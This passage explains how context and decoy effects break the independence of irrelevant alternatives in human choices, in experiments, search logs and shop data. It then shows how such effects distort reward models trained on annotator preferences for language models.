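A change of ranking can be sensible. In a 1957 example by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a man enters an unfamiliar restaurant, where the waiter offers him salmon or steak. He orders the salmon because he doesn't trust the kitchen with a steak. The waiter then returns and says there are also snails and frogs' legs. The man hates both but changes his order to steak, because a restaurant that serves such dishes probably has a good cook.

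As an invented example, suppose the salmon is worth 6 to him in any restaurant, while the steak is worth 10 in a good restaurant and 2 in a bad one. If he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the restaurant is good, the steak has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, so he orders salmon. Now suppose that 60 percent of good restaurants serve snails but only 10 percent of bad ones do. After hearing about the snails, he should raise his estimate of the chance that the restaurant is good to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.06) = 80 percent. The steak's expected value rises to 8.4, so he orders it. His choices violate IIA and regularity even though his tastes haven't changed, because the longer menu changed his estimate of how good the steak would be.

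In a similar example from 1993, the economist Amartya Sen described a person who might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Sen also discussed people whose rule for choosing depends on the menu, such as a polite guest who wants a large slice of cake but never takes the largest. Adding an even larger slice lets the guest take the one that was previously the largest. Huber and colleagues mention a diner who avoids the most expensive dish for a similar reason, and a woman in a small town who loses interest in a hat if the shop has a second one that someone else could buy.

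Such explanations can make any pattern of choices across menus consistent by counting "steak on a menu with snails" and "steak on a menu without snails" as different items. They can be tested only if there is an independent way to check that the menu was informative. One check is to give people the information in another way and see whether the effect disappears. Simonson came close to doing this by telling students the full range of each attribute on the market. Adding a third calculator should then have told them little more about what was available, but the compromise effect still appeared. Students could still have guessed that the middle model was the most typical or popular one.

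Participants can learn even less from a decoy when the options are gambles, because they already know the odds and prizes. A 28 percent chance of $30 contains no information about a 73 percent chance of $12 or a 28 percent chance of $33. Yet when the odds were shown as percentages, adding the $30 gamble as a decoy raised the share of the target, the $33 gamble, by 16 percentage points. If the decoy was informative, it can only have helped participants work out what the other two gambles were worth to them.

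#### Comparisons that help an uncertain chooser

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) make this argument in detail in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*. They model a person who gets two kinds of evidence about a set of gambles. One is an estimate of each gamble's expected value, which contains random error because it is hard to multiply a probability by a prize in one's head. The other is a set of simple comparisons, such as which of two prizes is larger, which also contain errors. The person then picks the gamble with the highest expected value given both kinds of evidence.

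A decoy, D, helps because the comparison with it is evidence that B is not the worst item. In the extreme case, someone has no idea what A, B and D are worth, so all six rankings are equally likely and B has a 50% chance of being worth more than A. If the person then notices that B beats D on every attribute, three rankings remain, from best to worst: A, B, D; B, A, D; and B, D, A. B is ahead of A in two of them, so choosing B is right two times out of three. The decoy matters less when the person has some estimate of each gamble's value, and not at all when the estimates are perfect.

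In simulations, the model of Howes and colleagues earned more than a version that did not use the comparisons, and it showed attraction, compromise and similarity effects. It also fits the finding that attraction effects weaken when the two main gambles differ more in value, since a person then needs less help from the decoy. The experiments also tend to obscure the cost of being wrong. In one experiment that Howes and colleagues discuss, the main gambles were an 83 percent chance of $12 and a 67 percent chance of $15. Both are worth about $10 on average, so participants who chose between them based on the decoy lost almost nothing. Tversky and Simonson took the opposite view, that in such cases "people err by complicating rather than by simplifying the task".

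This defense depends on where decoys come from. If inferior items turn up by chance, an item that beats one of them is more likely to be good. If a seller places the decoy beside whatever has the highest profit margin, beating the decoy is not evidence of value, and a person who relies on the comparison will overpay. Tversky likewise argued that shortcuts in general work as long as nobody designs the situation to exploit them.

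Repulsion effects are another difficulty for the theory. In the example with six equally likely rankings, the decoy is always evidence for the target. But if a weak grape drink makes people suspect that grape drinks are poor in general, the decoy is evidence against the target. A rational chooser could therefore show attraction or repulsion, depending on whether the decoy gives more information about the target's rank or about its type. The theory makes a firm prediction only if researchers first establish what people believe.

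The wheel experiment is harder for this account to explain. Reading a probability from a shaded area should make people's estimates of value less accurate, while comparing prizes of $33 and $30 remains just as easy. The account therefore seems to predict that people would rely on the decoy at least as much, but the decoy effect disappeared. People may simply not compare pictures the way they compare columns of figures, whether or not doing so would improve their choices.

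### Inferring preferences from choices

In Simonson's car experiment, the smoother car lost to its rival by 39 to 61 percent without a decoy, won by 62 to 33 with one decoy, and lost by 23 to 76 with the other. The choice without a decoy isn't necessarily the true preference, because a pair is also a choice set, and Luce and Raiffa's diner chose better from the longer menu. To decide which set to trust, an analyst needs to know why the choices changed as well as the choice probabilities.

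The answer affects how a service should use its data. If the added item gave people accurate information, their choices from the larger set are the better guide. If they wanted a choice they could defend to others, like the half of Simonson's participants who had an audience, their private choices are better evidence of what they would enjoy. If they couldn't tell which item was better, a reversal shows mainly that the two items are close in value, and the service loses little by recommending either.

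A fourth possibility is that people have one stable ranking but don't notice every item. Li, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Associative Networks in Decision Making*, model a person who notices each item with some fixed probability, may be reminded of other items by the ones they notice, and chooses the best available item that came to mind. In their example, a Xiaomi car reminds some buyers of the Porsche it resembles. Suppose a buyer likes the Porsche best but thinks of it unprompted only half the time. If the buyer independently notices the Xiaomi half the time, and it always reminds them of the Porsche, adding the Xiaomi raises the chance that they choose the Porsche from 50 to 75 percent. This violates regularity even though the ranking never changes. The proof above doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people consider every item.

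In this model, choices can reveal the ranking only if the data include the same items both when they are available and when they are visible but unavailable. An online shop has such data if it records which sold-out products remain on the page. If it logged only what customers could buy, its records would show the same choice set for both of Simonson's battery displays, and no reason for the 12-hour battery's share to fall from 66 to 40 percent.

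## What choice data from real users show

Experimenters decide which items each participant sees. Shops, search engines and streaming services have records from far more people, but their ranking programs chose what to show each person, often by predicting what that person would pick. These records can show that the odds of picking one item over another change from one set of items to another, but it is harder to show that the set caused the change.

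### Comparing odds in two sets

Most tests of consistency on real data test IIA, because it makes an exact prediction. A researcher takes two items that appear together in two different choice sets, calculates the odds of choosing one over the other in each set, and checks whether the odds differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose a travel app randomly assigns 2,000 users to two pages, with these invented results:

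| Items on offer | Red bus | Blue bus | Car | Odds of red bus to car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bus and car | 600 | – | 400 | 1.50 |
| Both buses and car | 300 | 300 | 400 | 0.75 |

The test compares the log odds, 0.405 and −0.288. They differ by 0.693, with a standard error of √(1/600 + 1/400 + 1/300 + 1/400) = 0.10. This difference is about seven standard errors, far too large to be due to chance, so IIA fails.

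For the thriller and the comedy in the first section's invented film counts, the log odds differ by 0.049, with a standard error of 0.081. A difference this small is no evidence of a violation.

With more than two sets, a researcher can fit one logit model to all of them and compare the predicted counts with the actual counts. For each item in each set, the researcher squares the difference and divides by the predicted count. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of these terms to measure misfit. The sum for the three rows of films is 2.2, and if IIA were true, chance would produce a sum at least that large about a third of the time.

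### How violations escape the tests

A test that finds no violation may have too little data to detect one. Suppose two products each get 5 percent of the picks on a page, and adding a third product changes the odds between them by 10 percent. A shop would need about 69,000 visitors to each version of the page, with and without the third product, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this change.

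Violations are also hard to detect because 20 items form more than a million possible sets, and a violation could occur in only a few of them. A test can be guaranteed to catch every possible violation only if the number of observations grows exponentially with the number of items.

Researchers need less data if they look only for certain kinds of violation. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) compares the logit model with an extension in which each item can raise or lower the score of every other item by a fixed amount. For 20 items, the extension has at most 380 of these adjustments to estimate. But it can miss an effect that appears only when two particular items are present together.

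Economists devised two well-known tests of IIA in the 1980s for data in which everyone chose from the same set. The Hausman–McFadden test fits a logit model with features such as price and travel time. It then removes one option, along with everyone who chose it, and fits the model again. If IIA holds, the two fits should give the features similar weights. The Small–Hsiao test is a variation on the same idea.

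The weakness of this approach is that nobody actually chose from the smaller set. Suppose 2,000 visitors choose among the three films, and the model has one score per film and no other features. Deleting the documentary and the 300 people who picked it leaves 1,000 picks for the thriller and 700 for the comedy. The odds between those two films are the same as before, whatever the visitors would have chosen without the documentary. The test can find a violation only through the features, so a mistake in how the model uses them can also affect the result.

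These tests also perform badly in simulations. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics, cites simulation studies by Fry and Harris and by Cheng and Long, in which both tests often rejected IIA at rates quite different from their chosen significance level, even in large samples. Cheng and Long called tests of this type "unsatisfactory for applied work". The Hausman–McFadden statistic can even be negative, although researchers compare it with a distribution that has no negative values.

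### Changes that the set did not cause

Even a large and reliable change in the odds may come from something besides the other items, most obviously position on the page. Nguyen (2026), in *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search*, analyzed searches in which the shopper clicked exactly one product. The first product in the list got the click 16.5 percent of the time, and the tenth 4.0 percent. If position explained this whole gap, two equally attractive lamps in first and tenth place would have odds of about 4 to 1, and swapping them would reverse the odds. The true effect of position is probably smaller, since the search engine tries to put better matches first.

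As the example of bus riders and drivers showed, differences between users can break IIA even if every user is consistent. *Discrete Choice & Applications*, by Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, gives an example with two kinds of traveler. Sixty percent rank the bus first, the metro second and the taxi last, and the other 40 percent rank them in reverse. The metro gets 40 percent of the choices when only the bus and metro are available, but none when the taxi is added. A recommender that shows everyone the same page should treat this as a real failure of IIA, because adding the taxi changes what the group chooses.

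Choice data are most misleading when different people see different sets of items. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) gives an example in which cat lovers pick a cat 90 percent of the time, dog lovers pick a dog 90 percent of the time, and nobody picks a fish. A pet site shows cat and dog to a group that is 80 percent dog lovers, and cat, dog and fish to a group that is 80 percent cat lovers.

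| Choice set | Mostly seen by | Picked the cat | Picked the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | dog lovers | 26% | 74% |
| cat, dog, fish | cat lovers | 74% | 26% |

The fish has no effect on anyone's choice, but adding it seems to raise the cat's share by 48 points, which would violate regularity as well as IIA. If the site had assigned the two sets at random to equal numbers of cat and dog lovers, the cat would have received half the picks in both.

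According to *Choice Set Confounding*, the problem disappears if the set people see doesn't depend on who they are, or if everyone has the same choice probabilities. Personalized recommenders violate both conditions, because they show different sets to people with different tastes. The paper also proves that a mixture of logit users who see different sets can produce any pattern of choice probabilities. So no pattern in a log is enough to prove that users reacted to the set. The paper reports evidence of the problem in two datasets of transport choices.

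Selection can also hide a violation of IIA. Suppose the travel app shows both buses mainly in districts with good bus service, where 75 percent of commuters ride the bus instead of 60 percent. Each bus then gets 37.5 percent of choices there and the car gets 25 percent. The odds of red bus to car are 1.50, the same as on the page with one bus. This matches what IIA predicts, even though the two buses are perfect substitutes.

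Random assignment solves this problem. A service with only old logs can compare the same users across different sets or adjust for what it knows about them, but it can't adjust for differences it never recorded.

### Results from different kinds of data

*On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Benson, Kumar and Tomkins, 2016) tests IIA on a variety of datasets. The tests all rely on the principle that if IIA holds, certain quantities must have the same distribution in different sets. In *When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice*, a talk that covers this work, Tomkins says of whether IIA holds, "Sometimes yes, sometimes no", and quotes Daniel McFadden's 1977 judgment that the conditions under which it holds are "surely delicate".

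The data in the talk include clicks on types of Japanese restaurant in search results, choices of transport, and listening records from the music service Last.fm. For the music data, the choice set is the last three genres a listener played, and the choice is the next genre, if it is one of those three. The researchers accounted for how recently the listener had played each genre. This removes one source of false violations but requires more data, because counting a genre as a separate item in each of the three positions turns ten genres into 30 items.

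Benson and colleagues also found that a nested logit model outperformed the ordinary logit model on real data, as one would expect if similar items take choices mainly from each other. But people with different tastes may have seen different sets. Listeners in effect created their own sets, and someone whose last three genres include hip-hop probably likes hip-hop more than most people do. The better fit therefore shows that the ordinary logit model leaves something out, but not necessarily that the other items in a set caused the difference.

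The same talk describes a study of restaurant choice based on 15.5 million Google Maps requests for directions to about 400,000 restaurants in the United States and Canada. One model scored each restaurant by its distance from the user. Another used only the number of restaurants that were closer to the user, so a restaurant's score depended on its competitors. The second model predicted new requests better, with a likelihood score of 4.6, compared with 3.9 for the distance model and 1.1 for a uniform guess. Using both features raised the score to between 5.1 and 5.3.

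When many other restaurants are closer, a restaurant two kilometers away seems to attract fewer people than the logit formula predicts. But the number of closer restaurants partly measures how dense the area is, and people in dense cities may be less willing to travel anyway. Requests for directions are also an imperfect record of where people ate, since regular customers rarely need them and some people look up a route but never go.

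Srikanth Jagabathula and Paat Rusmevichientong found a more serious failure in retail data, where some sales patterns fit no random utility model, so no fixed mix of tastes can explain them. A change in customers still could. If a shop stocks different products in different weeks and attracts different people each week, its records can violate regularity just as the pet site's did.

#### Violations in randomly chosen sets

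Corrêa and colleagues avoided much of this problem by running their own online surveys with a collection of 100 food images. They asked people which of three or four foods looked most similar to a target food. The answers are similarity judgments rather than preferences, but a model with one score per item would still imply IIA for any given target.

In the first survey, the researchers designed 19 pairs of questions to produce violations, and gave each of 207 participants one question from each pair at random. One pair offered a kiwi and a raspberry with either a strawberry or a pear as the third option. More people chose the green kiwi when the third option was the red strawberry, and more chose the red raspberry when it was the green pear. This is the substitution effect again, since the third fruit took choices from the one with the same color.

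In the second survey, the researchers drew four foods at random for each of the 100 targets and asked about all four and about each group of three. Each question received 30 answers on average. With all questions taken together, the test described above rejected IIA in both surveys, with p-values of 0.000015 and 0.00002. A second, Bayesian test gave weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.0056.

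Corrêa and colleagues also estimated how large the violations were. Their model adds a random adjustment to each item's score in each set, and the standard deviation of these adjustments measures the departure from IIA. This standard deviation was 0.29 in the designed survey and 0.21 in the random one. Adjustments of typical size change the odds between two items by a factor of about 1.5 in the first survey and 1.35 in the second. In both surveys, the standard deviation of the adjustments was about 14 percent of the overall spread of scores. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the violations were equally large in the two surveys, but substantial violations clearly didn't depend on handpicked questions.

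The researchers argue that differences between participants don't explain the violations. They calculated how surprising each person's answers were given everyone else's, and checked whether the gap between the most and least surprising participants was larger than expected. It was (p = 0.03), but removing one unusual participant raised the p-value to 0.27. This test is good at finding individuals who answer strangely, but it would probably miss two equally large groups, one matching foods by color and the other by ingredients, because neither group's answers would stand out. Such groups could produce violations even if every participant obeyed IIA.

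#### When attention spreads to other products

Li and colleagues, whose reminder model explained how a Xiaomi car could help Porsche, cite evidence that recommending some products also raises demand for products that nobody recommended. A test only for whether items take choices from each other would miss this. If both effects occur on the same page, they can partly cancel out in the totals.

### Look-alike products in search results

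Nguyen's study of an online shop gives the most detailed evidence of how similar items affect each other on real pages. It uses data from a mid-size retailer, released by Coveo, a search and recommendation software company. The data cover 819,516 searches and record which products the search engine returned and which the shopper clicked. The main analysis uses only 56,931 of these searches, about 7 percent, because it requires exactly one clicked product, at least five returned products, and complete information about every returned product. These searches returned 24,383 different products, usually 25 per search.

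#### Measuring the closest look-alike

The published data include an image vector for each product, a list of numbers that a program computed from its photograph, but not the photograph itself. Similar photographs should have similar vectors. For each product, Nguyen finds the most similar other product in the same search results. The product's distinctiveness is 1 minus the similarity between the two. If an office chair's closest match has a similarity of 0.95, the chair's distinctiveness is 0.05. If the same chair appears in another search where its closest match has a similarity of only 0.80, its distinctiveness is 0.20.

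When Nguyen pooled all the products, distinctiveness had no detectable relationship with clicks, even after adjusting for position and for how well each product matched the query. Pooling may hide an effect, because products that look unlike everything else in the shop tend to be niche items that fewer people want. Any given product might still get more clicks when it has no look-alike beside it.

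To separate these, Nguyen compared each product with itself across different searches. The typical product appeared in 17 of them, alongside different products each time. A product was more likely to be clicked when its closest look-alike was less similar than usual. A one-standard-deviation increase in distinctiveness raised the chance of a click by 0.35 percentage points. If shoppers clicked at random, a product's average chance would be 7.25 percent, so the gain is about 5 percent of that baseline.

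Nguyen checked the result by shuffling the images among products of the same broad category and repeating the analysis 200 times. The real estimate was larger than all 200 shuffled ones, so it depends on which product has which image. The estimate was about 3.5 times as large among the first ten products on the page and 6 times as large among the first five. Shoppers probably never saw many of the products further down, which would dilute the overall estimate. But products near the top get more clicks anyway, which may explain part of the increase.

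#### How large a violation this is

In a logit version of the analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in a product's distinctiveness raises its score by 0.032. This multiplies by 1.03 its odds of being chosen over a product whose distinctiveness hasn't changed. The change violates IIA, which requires those odds to stay the same, but the violation is small compared with the bus example, where an exact duplicate halves the odds.

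Nguyen didn't count how often two products reversed order. A 3 percent change in the odds could reverse their order only if they were already almost tied. Larger changes are possible for products near the top of the page or with very close look-alikes, but the average result is much stronger evidence against independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) than against a consistent ranking.

The effect was about twice as large when the products' written descriptions were similar as when they were clearly different. This suggests that look-alikes hurt each other because shoppers can't easily tell them apart. In the logit version, standing out helped products that matched the query well and products that matched it poorly by about the same proportion. The same proportional gain adds more percentage points to a product that already gets many clicks, so the seemingly larger gain for good matches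 doesn't mean that shoppers value distinctiveness more in them.

#### Extra clicks but few extra purchases

Shoppers bought the product or added it to the cart after 11.6 percent of clicks. This rate fell by 0.77 percentage points, or about 7 percent, for each standard deviation increase in distinctiveness. The purchase rate per click fell by about 5 percent.

Clicks on more distinctive products are on average 5 to 7 percent less likely to lead to a purchase. Nguyen applies these figures to the extra clicks, but they average over all clicks on those products, so the extra clicks must be much less likely to lead to a purchase than the figures suggest. If a product's clicks rise from 100 to 105 and none of the five extra clicks leads to a purchase, the purchase rate per click falls by 4.8 percent. The estimates are therefore compatible with extra clicks that almost never lead to a purchase.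 Purchases and cart additions per product shown barely changed, although the data aren't precise enough to rule out a small increase.

A recommender that treats each click as a reward of 1 would learn that a product is worth more on pages without a look-alike, even though the product mainly gets more attention there. If the reward were a purchase, the difference in learned value might mostly disappear.

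#### Contests between near-identical products

Nguyen also looked at 4,321 pairs of products in which each was the other's most similar product, the pair was among the most similar tenth in the data, and users clicked exactly one of the two. Users clicked the higher-placed product in 63.9 percent of these pairs, but the one that better matched the query in only 55.8 percent. The difference in price had no detectable effect.

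A program that learned from these clicks would therefore partly learn its own past ranking. But we can't attribute the 63.9 percent to position alone, because the search engine may have placed one product higher for good reasons that don't appear in the published data.

Nguyen expected look-alikes to interfere with each other more when they were close together on the page, but found no such pattern. It is also unclear whether the closest look-alike is what matters, because a product's average similarity to all the others predicted clicks at least as well as its similarity to the closest one. Several fairly similar products may do as much harm as one near-duplicate, or the average may be a less noisy measure.

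#### What the search logs leave open

The study is observational, so something else about the searches could explain the result. Comparing a product with itself controls for its lasting appeal, and comparing products within one search controls for anything that affects the whole page. But an unusual query might both leave a product without look-alikes on the page and make that product especially suitable. Nguyen calculates that an unmeasured factor explaining less than 1 percent of the remaining variation in both distinctiveness and clicks would reduce the estimate to zero.

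The logs also record which products the search engine returned, but not which ones the shopper saw or considered. A shopper may click on a product out of curiosity or to compare prices, not only because they prefer it. The data don't show whether shoppers were satisfied with what they bought.

The effect is also too small to improve a ranking much. Nguyen built a scoring rule from the earlier searches and tested it on 11,387 later ones. The rule scored 0.398 and the shop's own order scored 0.364, on a measure that equals 1 when the clicked product is always first. Adding distinctiveness left the rule's score at 0.398. The test used clicks on pages the shop had already arranged, so it can't show how shoppers would respond to a different page.

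### What a live test could settle

Nguyen's data can't show whether removing look-alikes from a shop's pages would help, because pages with more look-alikes did better overall. In a larger sample of 333,694 searches, a quarter led to a click, and the click rate was 4 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional visual variety on the page. The difference was 2.4 points after adjusting for how well the products matched the query and how similar they were in other ways. This is probably because a precise search, such as one for black office chairs, returns products that look alike, while a vague search returns a mixture that suits nobody well.

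Nguyen's simulations suggest that separating near-identical products would mainly shift clicks to them from other products, by about eight clicks per thousand searches that return such a pair. The simulations assume that the total number of clicks stays the same, so they can't show whether shoppers would find the page more useful.

Nguyen proposes a live test in which the shop randomly reorders products that match the query about equally well, while keeping the same pool of candidates. The shop would measure purchases, repeated searches and abandoned visits as well as clicks. This would show whether less repetitive pages serve shoppers better. It wouldn't necessarily show whether shoppers have a consistent ranking, because a page can improve without any two products changing places in a shopper's ranking.

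The shop could test for a reversal directly, using the definition of strong consistent preferences. It would choose two products, x and y, and two groups of companions, then build four pages, one for each pairing of a product with a group. x and y would take the same slot, and the shop would assign visitors to the pages at random. If x got more clicks than y with one group and fewer with the other, by more than chance could explain, no single ranking would fit.

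Such a test is feasible for a large service but difficult for a small one. Suppose click rates are about 7 percent, and x leads y by 0.35 percentage points with one group of companions and trails by 0.35 with the other, a difference as large as the average effect in Nguyen's study. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting each difference, the service would need roughly 85,000 visitors for each of the four pages, or 340,000 for a single pair of products.

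## What happens to reward models when human choices depend on the set

Pairwise comparisons don't show whether people's choices depend on the set, but reward models trained on them avoid the worst effects of this dependence. Xu and colleagues show that when annotators choose from three or more responses, the reward model can give its highest scores to the kind of response that fewer people want, and collecting more data doesn't help.

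Suppose annotators divide like the commuters choosing between two buses and a car. Sixty percent want an informative answer and 40 percent want a concise one. When they choose among two informative responses and one concise one, each informative response gets 30 percent of the choices and the concise one gets 40 percent. A logit model can match these shares exactly by scoring the concise response higher by ln(0.4/0.3) = ln(4/3), or 0.29. If the same people see only one response of each kind, the informative one wins 60 to 40, and a logit model fitted to those choices scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(3/2), or 0.41.

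### How large a majority has to be

In practice, a language model usually writes the responses, so the mix varies from set to set. Let z be the share of its responses that are of the majority's preferred kind, m the number of responses in each set, and p the majority's share of the annotators. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the reward model favors the minority's kind of response if p < F(z), where

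F(z) = (z − z^m) / (1 − z^m − (1 − z)^m)

F(z) is the average share of majority-type responses in the sets that contain both types. Sets with only one type don't show which type people prefer. If the reward model scored both types equally, it would predict that annotators pick the majority type in a fraction F(z) of the mixed sets. When the fraction they actually pick, p, is smaller than F(z), training lowers the majority type's score until the model's predictions match p.

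With pairs, every mixed set has one response of each kind. The formula becomes z(1 − z) / (2z(1 − z)), which is one half whatever z is, so any majority wins. In larger sets, the majority has to be larger than these thresholds:

| Share of responses of the majority's kind (z) | Sets of 2 | Sets of 3 | Sets of 4 | Sets of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 66% | 78% |
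| 90% | 50% | 63% | 71% | 85% |

If a share z = 80 percent of the responses are the kind the majority prefers, a 60 percent majority only ties with sets of three and loses with sets of four. Improving the language model can make this worse, because the more often it writes what most people want, the more those responses compete with each other. When z is above one half, the majority needed to win is always smaller than z, so the failure can happen only if the language model favors the majority's kind by more than the population does.

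The damage also depends on how hard the developer optimizes the scores. For z = 0.8, p = 0.6 and sets of four, the fitted gap in favor of the minority's kind is only about 0.30. With a fixed penalty of β = 1 for drifting from the starting model, the majority's kind would fall only from 80 to 75 percent of the output, but with β = 0.1 it would fall to 17 percent. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the penalty loses influence as the dataset grows, so the trained model ends up writing almost only the minority's kind. DPO doesn't avoid the problem, since Xu and colleagues prove that it leads to the same language model as fitting a reward model and then optimizing its scores.

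### A test with a neural reward model

Xu and colleagues also trained a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. They used one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and collected responses from GPT-3.5, whose answers tended to be brief, and GPT-4, whose answers tended to be more informative. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, asking it to choose as someone who wanted to learn more 70 percent of the time and as someone who wanted a concise answer 30 percent of the time.

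One training set had 800 pairs, each with one GPT-3.5 response and one GPT-4 response. The other had 800 sets of four, each with one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4. The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 response about 70 percent of the time in both formats. The reward model trained on pairs predicted the annotators' choice in about 70 percent of 1,000 new pairs. The one trained on sets of four did so in less than half of them and tended to score GPT-3.5's responses higher.

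The shares of choices in the sets of four explain the result. The GPT-3.5 response got about 30 percent and each GPT-4 response about 23 percent. Under IIA, a response that wins 30 percent of the time against one GPT-4 response should win only 12.5 percent against three.

The experiment is good evidence that a neural network inherits the flaw in the formula, but weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. It used a single factual question and simulated annotators, and the models are several generations old. The researchers also put three GPT-4 responses in every larger set. With that mix, GPT-4 needed more than 75 percent of the choices to win, so it was bound to lose with 70 percent.

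### Breaking larger sets into pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest converting choices from larger sets into pairs, and warn that this may have its own flaws. Whether it works depends on what the annotators record. If they only pick a favorite, the developer might count it as a win over each of the other responses. In the example with two informative responses and one concise one, each informative response would then beat the concise one in 30 percent of the records and lose to it in 40 percent. The fitted gap would be ln(4/3) in favor of the concise response, the same as before.

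Full rankings solve the problem in this example. The 60 percent who want an informative answer rank both informative responses above the concise one, so each informative response beats it 60 to 40. InstructGPT's annotators ranked the model responses they were shown, which protected its reward model from this failure.

### Why inclusive learning fails even with pairs

Some training methods, such as inclusive learning, fail with ordinary pairs. Inclusive learning tries to produce a language model whose responses reflect the range of preferences in the population. If 60 percent of people want a brief answer and 40 percent want a long one, the model should write brief answers 60 percent of the time. The method uses the language model's own probability for a response, P(x), in place of exp(v) in the logit formula, and has no separate reward model.

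When a brief answer wins 60 percent of its comparisons with a long one, training makes the brief answer 1.5 times as probable. But this applies to each individual wording. Suppose there are 10 ways to word the brief answer and N ways to word the long one. Each brief wording should be 1.5 times as probable as each long wording, so the total probability of a brief answer is

(10 × 1.5) / (10 × 1.5 + N) = 15 / (15 + N)

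With 10 long wordings this is 60 percent, as intended, but it falls to 13 percent with 100 and 1.5 percent with 1,000. IIA causes this problem when the trained model divides its probability among all possible wordings, even though no annotator saw more than two responses. Long answers can usually be worded in many more ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect the method to favor long answers. They prove that a related method, sequence likelihood calibration, fails in the same way.

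Ordinary reward learning does not favor an answer just because it can be worded in more ways. It multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the score, and the starting model has already divided each answer's probability among its wordings. If an answer has more wordings, each one starts with less probability, and the answer's total stays the same.

### What pairwise scores average over

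Training on pairs protects a reward model from vote splitting, but its ranking can still depend on which responses are in the dataset. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute this to hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. When a developer breaks rankings into pairs, the other responses the annotator saw also become hidden context.

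A Bradley–Terry model has to average over hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does this by ranking items by their Borda count, which is an item's average chance of being chosen over the items in the dataset. The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often, that there is plenty of data and that the model can give each item any score.

In the best fit, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An item with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it has more predicted wins. The order of the scores must therefore match the order of the actual win rates, which is why gamble B came first in the ranking fitted to the three gambles.

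Win rates don't measure how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. As an illustration, suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20 percent of users who need it and −1 point to each of the others. Including it is better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But a response that includes it loses 80 percent of comparisons with one that leaves it out, so the reward model scores it lower.

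No training method can fully repair this with the same data, because the records don't include how strongly anyone prefers one item to another. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that two populations can make identical choices between two items while their average rewards differ by any amount.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should at least detect disagreement. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the ranges were wide where the two goals conflicted. Marking down responses with wide ranges made the reward model much less likely to give the higher score to answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety training. Each response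 still has the same range in every choice set, so the method doesn't model context effects.

### Near-duplicates in the training data

A win rate depends on the opponents, so adding copies of one opponent can change the ranking of the others. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example with three types of annotators and three responses. On average, annotators choose a over b 64 percent of the time, b over c 64 percent of the time, and c over a 55 percent of the time. Adding up each response's chances, with one half for the comparison with itself, gives these totals:

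| Response | Total with a, b and c | Total after adding a copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy of c moves b from second place to first, even though nobody's choice between a and b has changed, because b usually beats c and now gets credit for doing so twice. An exact duplicate helps c relative to items that c usually beats and hurts it relative to items that usually beat c. This differs from vote splitting, where a duplicate hurts the item it resembles.

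Procaccia and colleagues want a method whose scores barely change when someone adds a near-duplicate. They represent each response as a point in space, so that similar responses are close together. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new response within ε of an old one has two consequences:

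1. No old response's score changes by more than δ.
2. The new response's score is within δ of the score of the one it resembles.

The definition applies when the data match the population's true win rates for every pair. If the data were sparse, a near-duplicate could add useful information, so the scores should change.

The example shows that standard reward learning fails this test. A developer could merge exact duplicates. For near-duplicates, Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The training program multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the weights of both responses. Near-duplicates divide one region between them, so together they count for about as much as a single response would.

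For example, suppose the space is a square with responses at three of its corners. The two at opposite corners have weights of 0.375 each, and the one between them has 0.25. If someone adds a response close to one of the opposite corners, the new response and its neighbor have a combined weight of 0.42, while the other two have 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that their method is robust if people's rewards change only gradually across the space.

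They also tested the method with descriptions of Paris that emphasized food, art or romance. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotators. With standard training, romance descriptions had the highest average score in the original dataset, but art descriptions had the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weights, the averages stayed about the same.

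This test used a single prompt and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is. The weights also depend on how the developer measures distance. The test used numerical representations of the text, which may place two answers close together even if they contradict each other on the point a reader cares about. The developer must also define the space of possible responses, because each weight is a share of that space, though the Paris test gave similar results with several choices of space.

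### Replacing the voting rule

Researchers who treat reward learning as a kind of election usually use "IIA" for a different condition than Luce's ratio rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses Arrow's condition, which requires the group's order of two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

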